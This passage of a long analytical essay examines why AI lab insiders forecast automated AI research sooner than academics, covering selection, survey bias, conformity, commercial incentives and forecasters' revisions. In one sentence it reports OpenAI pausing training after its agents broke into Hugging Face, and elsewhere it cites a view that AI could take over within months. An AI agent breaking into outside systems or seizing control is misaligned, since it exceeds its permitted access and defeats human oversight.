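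The result depends on how much more likely believers are to join. In the table, every believer expects automated research in 2030, and everyone else expects it in 2050.

| How likely believers are to join, compared with others | Believers among lab staff | Median date at the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20% | 2050 |
| Twice as likely | 33% | 2050 |
| Five times as likely | 56% | 2030 |
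| Ten times as likely | 71% | 2030 |

The median date jumps by twenty years once believers make up more than half of the staff. The average moves less. If believers are five times as likely to join, the average is 2039 at the labs and 2046 in the whole field. A fairly modest difference in who applies for jobs can therefore produce a gap of decades between two medians.

Nobody has measured how much a belief in imminent automation raises the chance that someone joins a lab. If the effect were strong throughout the AI industry, company staff on the LEAP panel should have given clearly different forecasts from computer scientists, but *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences. However, most of the panel's industry members work at companies other than the leading labs, and the belief is probably a weaker reason to apply to those companies.

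A second selection effect determines which insiders' forecasts the public hears. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI to arrive in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. Similarly, if a podcast host asks ten lab researchers what life will be like in 2030, only those who expect automated research by then will bring it up, and listeners could easily conclude that the whole lab expects it too.

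### A similar gap before the present labs

By 2015, researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) were already predicting human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers were. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, compared public predictions made since 2000. The median date among AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than among other AI researchers, and about 85% of AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher did. Unreleased language models and coding agents can't explain that gap, because it existed before today's tools did.

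The sample had only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that found a smaller difference. Participants at a conference on AGI gave a median date of 2040, and a group of the most cited AI researchers gave 2050. The mean dates were almost the same, 2073 and 2072, although a few very late answers can dominate a mean.

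Optimists may have chosen to work on AGI because they thought it was achievable. Alternatively, AGI researchers may have known more about the subject, or been too hopeful about their own projects, as people often are. Grace considered whether the pattern of predicted dates could show which explanation was right. If AGI researchers were too hopeful, for example, their predicted waits might all be shorter than other researchers' by the same fraction. If optimists were more likely to join the field, AGI researchers' dates should look like the earlier part of everyone else's. But Grace found that the explanations predict such similar curves that the data couldn't distinguish them.

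AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the observed gap of about two decades as roughly the most that selection could account for. Selection explains less of the gap if knowledge or wishful thinking also contributed. The same limit applies to the gap between insiders and academics today.

### Who stays at a university, and who answers surveys

Selection also affects who stays in academia. Hoskins argues that many academics avoid companies because they want to choose their own questions and publish under their own names. At a company, they might have to maintain a system built by dozens of other people, and their work might never be made public. These reasons don't involve forecasts, but people who love working on new ideas probably also tend to think that progress depends on new ideas, and so expect automated AI research to take longer.

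Even so, the departure of believers can't explain much of why academics forecast later dates, because labs employ a small part of the field. In the example, 964 researchers remain after the labs have hired, and 180 of them are believers, so the believers' share falls from 20% to 19%. AI Impacts makes the same point about its own comparison, noting that when a small group splits off from a large one, most of the bias ends up in the small group. The share of believers could fall much further in a subfield such as language models if labs hire a large part of it.

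AI Impacts also argues that optimists are more likely to go into AI, which would make even academics' dates too early. Superforecasters are a useful comparison because most of them qualified by predicting world politics, not by being optimistic about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 round, their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. If selection had made the experts' dates much too early or much too late, one might expect a bigger difference. The comparison isn't fully independent, because superforecasters can read surveys of experts before they answer.

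Surveys add another kind of selection because people choose whether to reply. About 15% of the authors contacted for the 2023 survey took part. The organizers tried to keep enthusiasts from dominating by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress and by paying $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. This seems to have worked, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would reach human level. But it also means that most of the answers behind the 2047 date came from people who hadn't thought about the question very much. Respondents skipped the question about automating the job of AI researcher more often than any other, and about one in ten declined to answer one version of it.

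Industry staff were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This probably had little effect on the forecast date. Suppose 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, which would mean about 18% of respondents did. Correcting for this would raise industry's share of the sample by ten percentage points. Even if industry staff put the chance of human-level machines by a given year 20 points higher than academics did, the overall figure would rise by only two points.

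The survey doesn't suggest that industry staff and academics disagree by nearly that much. The researchers checked whether respondents' answers were linked to several characteristics, including whether they worked in industry or academia. Most showed no statistically significant link, and the paper reports no difference in forecast dates between industry and academia. Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful about the consequences, giving a median 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics. But "industry" covers every company whose staff publish at these conferences, so the result is weak evidence about the frontier labs.

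Low response rates are a bigger problem in surveys that demand more time. Only 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished their long survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Correcting for experience and region had little effect on the main results, but the researchers couldn't observe or correct for the opinions of people who didn't take part.

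### Agreeing with colleagues

Social conformity, unlike selection, changes what people believe, or at least what they say, after they arrive. In the example, the labs employ 20 believers in early automation and 16 others. If half of those 16 adopt the majority view, 28 of the 36 staff are believers, or 78%. If half of the 180 believers at universities also adopt the majority view there, only 9% of academics are still believers. Conformity then widens the gap between the two groups from 37 percentage points, the result of selection alone, to 68.

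A professor who fears ridicule might privately expect automated research by 2030 and never mention it. If many academics were hiding such beliefs, confidential surveys should reveal them, but the 2023 survey produced a date of 2047. Fear of seeming like a crank could still discourage academics from thinking about the question long enough to form a different view.

The lab researchers also spoke to Field and colleagues anonymously, so they had little reason to repeat their employers' message. Most still saw a clear path to automated AI research. That suggests their optimism is sincere, though their coworkers could have influenced it without the researchers noticing.

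Disagreement may have become more awkward at the labs since then. According to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The view is therefore common among insiders, but the number of signatures doesn't measure what share of them hold it, because people who disagree don't sign. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement, so an employee of either who doubts it now disagrees with the company's official position. Academics may be under less pressure than they were, since a leading machine learning conference hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026.

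Tracking the same researchers' forecasts as they change jobs would help to separate the effect of who joins the labs from the effect of working there. A researcher who gives an earlier date after joining a lab might have learned something there or might just be agreeing with new colleagues. Whether the researcher keeps that date after leaving can help to distinguish these explanations.

| Main cause of the gap | When joining a lab | After a year there | After returning to a university |
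|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Date is already early | Little change | Little change |
| Learning from evidence | Date is like other academics' | Earlier | Stays early unless the evidence changes |
| Conformity | Date is like other academics' | Earlier | Moves back towards academics' |

None of the surveys described so far tracks people this way. LEAP comes closest because it questions the same people repeatedly. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 15% raised their forecast of AI's impact and 11% lowered it by more than one point on LEAP's scale. The published results don't show whether any of them had changed employer.

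The mixed views of the four former insiders interviewed don't settle the question either, because people might become more sceptical after leaving a lab, or sceptics might be more likely to leave. One of the four credited first-hand experience, which suggests learning, but someone who had gradually absorbed their colleagues' opinions might give the same explanation.

### Why selection doesn't show who is wrong

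In the example with 1,000 researchers, the labs would employ 20 believers and 16 others whether automated research arrived in 2029 or 2060. The fact that believers join labs and sceptics stay at universities therefore doesn't show that either group is wrong.

How much weight the 200's views deserve depends on why they believed in early automation to begin with. If they were simply optimistic by temperament, finding many of them at the labs is no evidence that they are right. If they understood the trends sooner than other researchers, the labs hired people whose judgement deserves more weight. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* accepts that the leaders of AI companies are selected for optimism, but argues against ignoring them, because they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though somewhat too optimistic.

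Selection changes how much weight lab employees' agreement deserves. A new employee may feel reassured to find that 56% of colleagues expect automation soon, but in the example they are a majority only because believers applied more often. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond whatever persuaded them before they applied.

It also misleads people who listen to both sides. As AI Impacts points out, sorting optimists into one group biases the overall picture only if some groups supply more of the predictions than their size warrants. A journalist who interviewed ten lab researchers and ten academics from the example would find, on average, that 37% of them were believers, nearly twice the share in the field, because half of the interviewees would come from labs that employ fewer than 4% of the researchers.

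## Commercial incentives and public statements

A company that is about to automate its own research is more attractive to investors and recruits, and harder for politicians to ignore, than one that might do so in twenty years. Critics therefore suspect that the dates AI companies give in public are too early. The incentive is large. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Such valuations depend heavily on timing. For investors who discount future profits by 15% a year, profits from automated research that begin in 2028 are worth about 2.7 times as much today as the same profits beginning in 2035.

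Commercial incentives could make public dates too early in three ways, and only the first involves lying. Company leaders might name a year that they privately consider too early. They might also sincerely believe in an early date because their shares and life's work depend on fast progress, which gives them little reason to look for doubts. Or the staff might be unbiased as a group, but the company might let only researchers with early dates speak publicly. Suppose 100 researchers at a lab have median dates spread evenly from 2027 to 2046, five for each year. Half of them expect automated research by the end of 2036, but if the ten with the earliest dates give all the interviews, the public hears 2027 or 2028.

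These mechanisms should leave different traces.

| Cause of the early public dates | The same people's confidential dates | Their dates after they leave and sell their shares | Confidential dates from a random sample of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exaggeration | Later | Later at once | Later |
| Sincere belief shaped by interest | The same | Later, perhaps slowly | Also early |
| Choice of speakers | The same | No change | Later |

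Another check, mainly for exaggeration, is whether insiders make statements that could hurt the company. Someone exaggerating to raise the share price is unlikely to say things that could lower it.

### Targets and forecasts

Some public dates are goals rather than forecasts, including OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki presented it on a livestream in October 2025, on the day the company announced its restructuring and a revised agreement with Microsoft. The Information described it as a "very specific prediction". By June 2026 their wording was weaker. Gizmodo quotes them as writing that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working with its own researchers, which almost no outcome could prove wrong.

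A target doesn't imply any particular probability. A manager who wants staff to hurry might pick a date they have a 30% chance of meeting, while one who has to promise customers a delivery date might want 90%. The difference matters because the same target can go with very different median dates. Suppose that, from October 2025 on, an automated researcher that doesn't yet exist has the same chance of arriving in each month. March 2028 was 29 months away, so if *p* is the chance of meeting the goal, the median wait in months is:

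29 × log(0.5) / log(1 − *p*)

| Chance of meeting the March 2028 goal | Median date |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2041 |
| 30% | Mid-2030 |
| 50% | March 2028 |
| 70% | Early 2027 |

If OpenAI's leaders thought they had a 10% chance, their median would be only six years before the surveyed authors' median of 2047, though that date is for a much harder milestone. This calculation crudely assumes a constant monthly chance. The chance probably rises over time, which would move the calculated medians closer to March 2028 but keep them in the same order.

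The 10% row is probably too low for OpenAI. The company met its earlier goal of a research intern on schedule, at least by its own measurements, and a company that sets itself goals with a 10% chance of success would miss nine out of ten. However, one success isn't enough to tell whether the chance is closer to 50% or 90%.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also reports that Jack Clark puts the chance of an AI building its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. Unlike OpenAI's target, this is a forecast. If Clark is biased, his probability is too high, whereas OpenAI could miss its target without anyone at the company having misjudged anything.

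### What insiders say in confidence

If early dates were mostly marketing, lab researchers should give later ones in private. Field, who promised his interviewees anonymity, found that leading AI researchers "often sincerely believe" that self-improving AI is a few years away. He accepts that the companies have every incentive to exaggerate, but no longer thinks it safe to dismiss the idea as hype. His finding is decent evidence that researchers are not widely pretending, but weaker evidence about chief executives, because nobody has compared their private dates with their public ones.

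Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 allows a similar comparison, because METR read a less redacted version. In that version, Anthropic was more open to the possibility that AI had doubled the speed of research, so its public claims were, if anything, more cautious. But a doubling was close to the company's own early warning threshold, which gave it a reason to report a low number. Companies may want investors to believe that AI is speeding up research, while also wanting regulators to believe that the speedup isn't dangerous.

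In confidential surveys, experts in policy and the wider AI industry mostly gave rapid progress by 2030 a probability of 30% or less, which is hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027. Leaders may be exaggerating, or the most optimistic people may simply become the public voices of AI companies. Few of those surveyed were lab insiders, so the difference could also mean that staff at ordinary AI companies expect slower progress than staff at the frontier labs.

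### What people say after they leave

Jacob Coxon gave up a good deal of potential money when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months, and employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In his resignation post, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

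Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could profit from enthusiasm about AI. But his post was a strange way to create it, because he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". The post also brought him attention, with more than 115 million views within days. His claim was about danger, not about when AI will do all AI research. AI that could kill everyone by 2030 would have to be extremely capable by then, so the two are connected, but he could believe in the danger without expecting full automation by any particular year.

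Two of his former colleagues supported him in public while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If senior staff also expect automated research sooner and make most of the public statements, the public will hear earlier dates than the typical employee would give.

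David Robinson's departure from OpenAI in October is less relevant to forecast dates. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He complained that the company moves from launch to launch without enough care. In an essay quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's method of trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these grow as systems become more capable. Someone who expected automated research in 2045 could make the same complaint. Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and may still hold shares in it.

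Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Fortune (2024) reported that after leaving, he still believed the company was "fairly close" to AGI. So at least one former insider still expected AGI soon when he no longer had a lab job to protect, though early dates have since become part of his reputation as a forecaster.

None of these cases supports the idea that insiders give early dates only to protect their shares. But most people who resign publicly over the dangers of AI expect powerful AI soon. An employee who decides that automation is decades away has no reason to write an open letter and will probably just take another job. The four former insiders whom Field and his colleagues interviewed had mixed views, which suggests that public resignations give a one-sided picture.

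### A request for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,224 people had signed it by the following day. The signatories warn that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and say that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement.

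The sentence about timing is weaker than the headlines suggested: "The world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research." It gives no date, and "could be close" is compatible with a low probability. It also describes what the companies believe, so someone who doubted that automation was close could still sign. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down.

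The request still counts somewhat against the theory that labs talk about automated research only to attract money, because a leader who cared only about the share price would have little reason to help governments learn how to slow the company down. But the signatories didn't ask for a slowdown now, so signing did the companies little harm. Rules that slowed everyone equally might even protect the companies already in the lead. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that favour themselves.

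Individual signatories had less to gain. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from launch day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Signing anonymously doesn't bring fame or a better job, so those 267 people were probably sincere.

Andrew Trask estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind lab. His employee totals came from LinkedIn and include staff who do no research, so the percentages don't measure how many researchers expect early automation. Signatories at Meta also described the timeline differently, and a journalist with room for one quotation would probably choose the chief scientist's. Shengjia Zhao, who holds that post, wrote that the labs were "very close" to AI that surpasses the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Michael Tontchev,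 a Meta engineer who works on safety tests, expected superhuman AI in three to ten years.

### Warnings as advertising

A warning that a product may soon escape human control also implies that the product is powerful. Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds itself urged the world to keep the option of a pause. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was also preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. "The safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar," the Miami Herald remarked. The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because a company that raises money constantly will publish almost anything close to a fundraising round.

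Anthropic's statements to prospective shareholders are a better test. If warnings of danger attract buyers, the company should emphasise them in its filing for the share sale, published in October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words in the section on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the section's length reflects legal caution more than marketing.

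Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz thinks the danger is very great, so he would probably find most filings too mild. Even so, if the warnings were advertisements, one would expect the company to emphasize the danger in its filing, and he found the opposite. He also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

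Anthropic therefore seems to have played down the danger when addressing investors while still promising automated research. That weakens the case that its warnings are advertising but strengthens the case that its dates are, since early automation is part of what the company is selling.

Warnings can also hurt a company's business. Later in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Nothing shows that the report caused the order, but a company that calls its technology dangerous has reason to expect that a government might restrict its sales. OpenAI also accepted a setback when it paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman then said that the world may have to "pace the rate of AI development", as quoted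 in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause was limited, since OpenAI started training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

The labs' spending is stronger evidence that they believe what they say. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Leaders who privately expected slow progress would be taking an enormous risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise treats investments as informed bets by people with something to lose. However, much of the money belongs to investors, and the chips would still earn money by serving customers if automated research came late.

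### What academics stand to lose

Academics also have incentives, most of which favour predicting later dates. A professor's expertise loses value if AI can soon do the same work. Professors can more easily recruit doctoral students and justify five-year grants if people expect human researchers to still have jobs in five years. They may also worry that predicting an early date would make them look gullible. But researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have an incentive to predict early dates, because they can argue for funding on the grounds that little time is left.

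If self-interest shaped academics' forecasts, academics would expect their own job to last unusually long. The authors surveyed in 2023 did put AI researcher among the last jobs that machines would take over, but they ranked surgeon similarly late, and both jobs may simply be hard to automate.

Few superforecasters have careers in AI research to protect, yet their median date for AGI was only three years earlier than the LEAP experts'. Unless the superforecasters largely copied the experts, self-interest probably doesn't add decades to academics' AGI forecasts.

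Academics also have less reason to distort their answers deliberately, because surveys don't publish individual replies under people's names, while lab leaders speak on the record and have an audience to impress. Comparing a chief executive's interview with a professor's questionnaire therefore exaggerates the difference between the two professions. The professions also overlap. Dawn Song, one of the university researchers behind the 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice-president at Meta.

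### How large the bias could be

Commercial incentives probably make the labs' public forecasts somewhat too early, more through the choice of speakers and wishful thinking than through deliberate exaggeration. Wishful thinking is the hardest of these to test for, because people who sincerely believe their forecasts will pass most tests of honesty. Coxon saw something like it at Anthropic, where what he called "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help people justify pushing ahead.

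A financial stake doesn't always lead to a forecast of early automation. Ege Erdil, who argued that the wait would be decades long, co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that builds training data for automating software engineering. In 2025 he still argued that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks on its own, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Mechanize may benefit if AI still has a lot to learn, but its investors would presumably prefer a shorter wait.

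The gap also predates most of the money in AI. By 2015, when no lab was worth close to a trillion dollars, AGI researchers were already giving much earlier dates than other AI researchers.

Forecasts from people outside the labs put a rough upper limit on the direct effect of commercial incentives. Amodei named 2026 or 2027, the median AI safety leader said 2033, and the surveyed authors and LEAP experts gave 2047 and 2050. Most safety leaders have no AI company to promote, yet their date is 14 to 17 years earlier than those of the last two groups. Amodei's date is only six or seven years earlier than theirs, and private knowledge, looser definitions and personal optimism must account for some of that difference. By this estimate, commercial incentives directly explain less than a third of the total gap. Their indirect effect could be larger, because safety leaders listen to lab leaders,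 and a chief executive's exaggerated date may have made their own dates earlier.

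## How insiders disagree and revise their dates

The heads of the leading labs all benefit from optimism about AI and can all try unreleased models, but their dates still differ by years. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave 2026 or 2027 as the date for AI that matches or beats people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave 2030 to 2035. The reasons insiders give for changing their dates show which evidence persuades them.

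### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Anthropic seems to be the only AI company with an official forecast, according to Ryan Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by Redwood Research. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In September 2025, Jack Clark confirmed that this was still roughly the company's view.

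Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work by itself on tasks that take weeks. The company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Greenblatt infers that such a system could do virtually all AI R&D without human help, along with most office work that people can do remotely. He would call the prediction clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do these things by the start of July 2027. The prediction therefore includes full automation of AI R&D, which is more than OpenAI promised for a year later.

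The company's statements don't specify a probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but Anthropic and Amodei have also used phrases such as "could" and "pretty well on track", which might mean only 25%. Greenblatt assumed they meant about 50%. His own estimate in autumn 2025 was 6%.

To see what the prediction required, Greenblatt compressed the *AI 2027* scenario into 60% of its original time. On that schedule, AI would make Anthropic's research engineers five times as fast by September 2026, replace them by December, and do all AI R&D by February 2027. If the trend in time horizons continued, AI would be much less capable, succeeding at 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026. He thought that only a breakthrough could close the gap, and that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen about once a decade.

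Amodei has since changed his wording. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws, the regular gains that come from more computing power, continue "for only a year or two longer" (Amodei, 2026). That points to between mid-2027 and mid-2028, a few months to more than a year later than his earlier forecast. The new forecast also depends on the scaling laws continuing. Someone who gave this a 60% chance and meant 80% by "likely" would be giving powerful AI a 48% chance by that route.

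By September, Amodei was more alarmed. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that labs must slow down. If they do, AI will be able to do all AI research before a company lets it.

So far Anthropic's own slowdown is small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a follow-up essay in which Amodei promises that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Häggström, who wants the company to stop altogether, supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of self-improvement and extreme capabilities. With six 14-day waits, the policy could delay automated research by 84 days.

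### Dates from the other labs

In the May 2026 issue of Import AI, Jack Clark gave at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. If he meant exactly 60%, and the chance of it happening is the same each month, his median is about April 2028. Someone who still gave even odds for early 2027 should have given well over 60% for the end of 2028. Clark's median therefore seems to have been about a year later than Anthropic's official one, unless he meant "at least" very loosely.

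OpenAI gave no probability for its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki gave none when they worded the goal more weakly in June 2026.

Some lab staff have expected much slower progress. In mid-2025 Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that shortages of data and slow experiments would make AI's self-improvement take about a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that these bottlenecks existed but replied that everyone already knew about them, and that Wei hadn't explained why the process would take ten years instead of one.

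| Who | When | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "We expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities between 2030 and 2035 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | At least a 60% chance by the end of 2028 that AI could build its own successor |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | Powerful AI likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two |
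| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | June 2026 | AI "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028 |

The milestones differ, so the years aren't directly comparable. But different definitions don't easily explain the gap between Anthropic's forecast and Hassabis's. Powerful AI is at least as demanding as what Hassabis described, yet Anthropic expected it three to nine years earlier.

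### People who have left

Former insiders disagree even more. Kokotajlo now expects AI to be able to replace a lab's human researchers in 2027. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Others who helped build today's models have given much later dates. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in 2024, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. A month later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and the founder of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, said that AI that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, has long argued that making language models larger will never produce human-level intelligence.

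These statements are about a year old, and none is specifically about AI R&D. Karpathy and Sutskever spoke before agents wrote most of the code at the leading labs, and before METR's report on Anthropic. They may have changed their forecasts since, as many people have. But in late 2025, people who had worked on similar models at the same company gave forecasts that differed by most of a decade.

Financial interests don't neatly explain the insiders' different dates either. Kokotajlo has no lab to promote. Sutskever and LeCun do, but their companies are built around new ideas, which investors have little reason to back if the present approach is about to succeed, so a later date helps them attract funding more than an earlier one would.

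### Why the AI Futures Project moved later, then earlier

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, have left the clearest record of changing their minds. They publish the inputs to their forecasts, so readers can see which assumption led them to change a date.

The timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was already somewhat later than 2027. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The team's model gave December 2028, but he had added time because he suspected that the model contained unnoticed mistakes.

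Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. Using a new forecasting model at the turn of the year, Kokotajlo put his median for the automated coder at late 2029 and Lifland put his at early 2032, even though this milestone is slightly easier than the superhuman coder. They also came to think they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research at the start of the scenario.

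Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct misunderstandings after news coverage of the new dates. They described the change as gradual. They also switched the model's public website from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo's. With the same equations and data, the two men's settings gave dates more than two years apart.

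Their dates then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which came out in April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Two inputs had changed:

- **The doubling time of METR's time horizons.** Both men had used 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now used 4 and Lifland 4.5, because METR had revised its measurements and new models had kept up the fast growth of recent years.
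- **The time horizon that an automated coder needs.** Kokotajlo cut this from three years to one, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In a rough calculation, the faster doubling time shortens the wait more than the lower requirement does. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks with 80% success, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Three years of work is then 12.6 doublings away, or 69 months at the old pace. Shortening the doubling time to four months cuts the wait to 50 months, and reducing the requirement to one year of work cuts it further, to 44. The project's model also lets growth speed up over time, so its waits are shorter, but the pace of doubling probably mattered most there too.

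The weakness of this method is that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project therefore added two methods in August 2026, one extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue and the other extrapolating uplift in coding.

The uplift method starts from how many times as fast engineers work with AI. A factor of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters track the amount above 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady pace. If *u* is today's factor, *U* is the factor at which AI could replace the engineers, and *d* is the doubling time, then:

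wait = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a factor of 2 today and 20 for the automated coder, with the amount above 1 doubling every five months. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

| Engineers' speed with AI, August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
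| 1.2 times (top of the range in METR's late-2025 trial) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff poll) | 5 months | September 2027 |

If two people agree about everything else, the one who believes the staff poll therefore gets a date 20 months earlier than the one who relies on the trial. That difference is small next to the two-decade gap between the lab leaders' dates and the surveyed authors' dates. METR thought its trial understated the benefit, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

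The doubling time is harder to estimate. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the factor rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that uplift grows more slowly.

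The three methods gave similar dates, which reassured him. Lifland still added time for flaws in the model and possible data shortages. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model too confident and reduced its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### Eleven weeks later

The August forecasts lasted less than three months. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers and no people than the world's best researchers and no AI. People might still add something at that point, so the milestone is a little short of full automation of AI R&D.

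METR's figures imply that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive, had given that less than a 4% chance. The forecasters tried several ways to account for the surprise. Extending the trend in Anthropic's own automation ratings gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model in which AI had reached that speedup by November, the median was February 2027. They settled on dates within this range and warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors.

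| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

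The last row is for a harder milestone than the others, so Lifland's forecast moved even more than the table shows. Mowshowitz also read METR's report but didn't go as far. He worries that some people are overreacting and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

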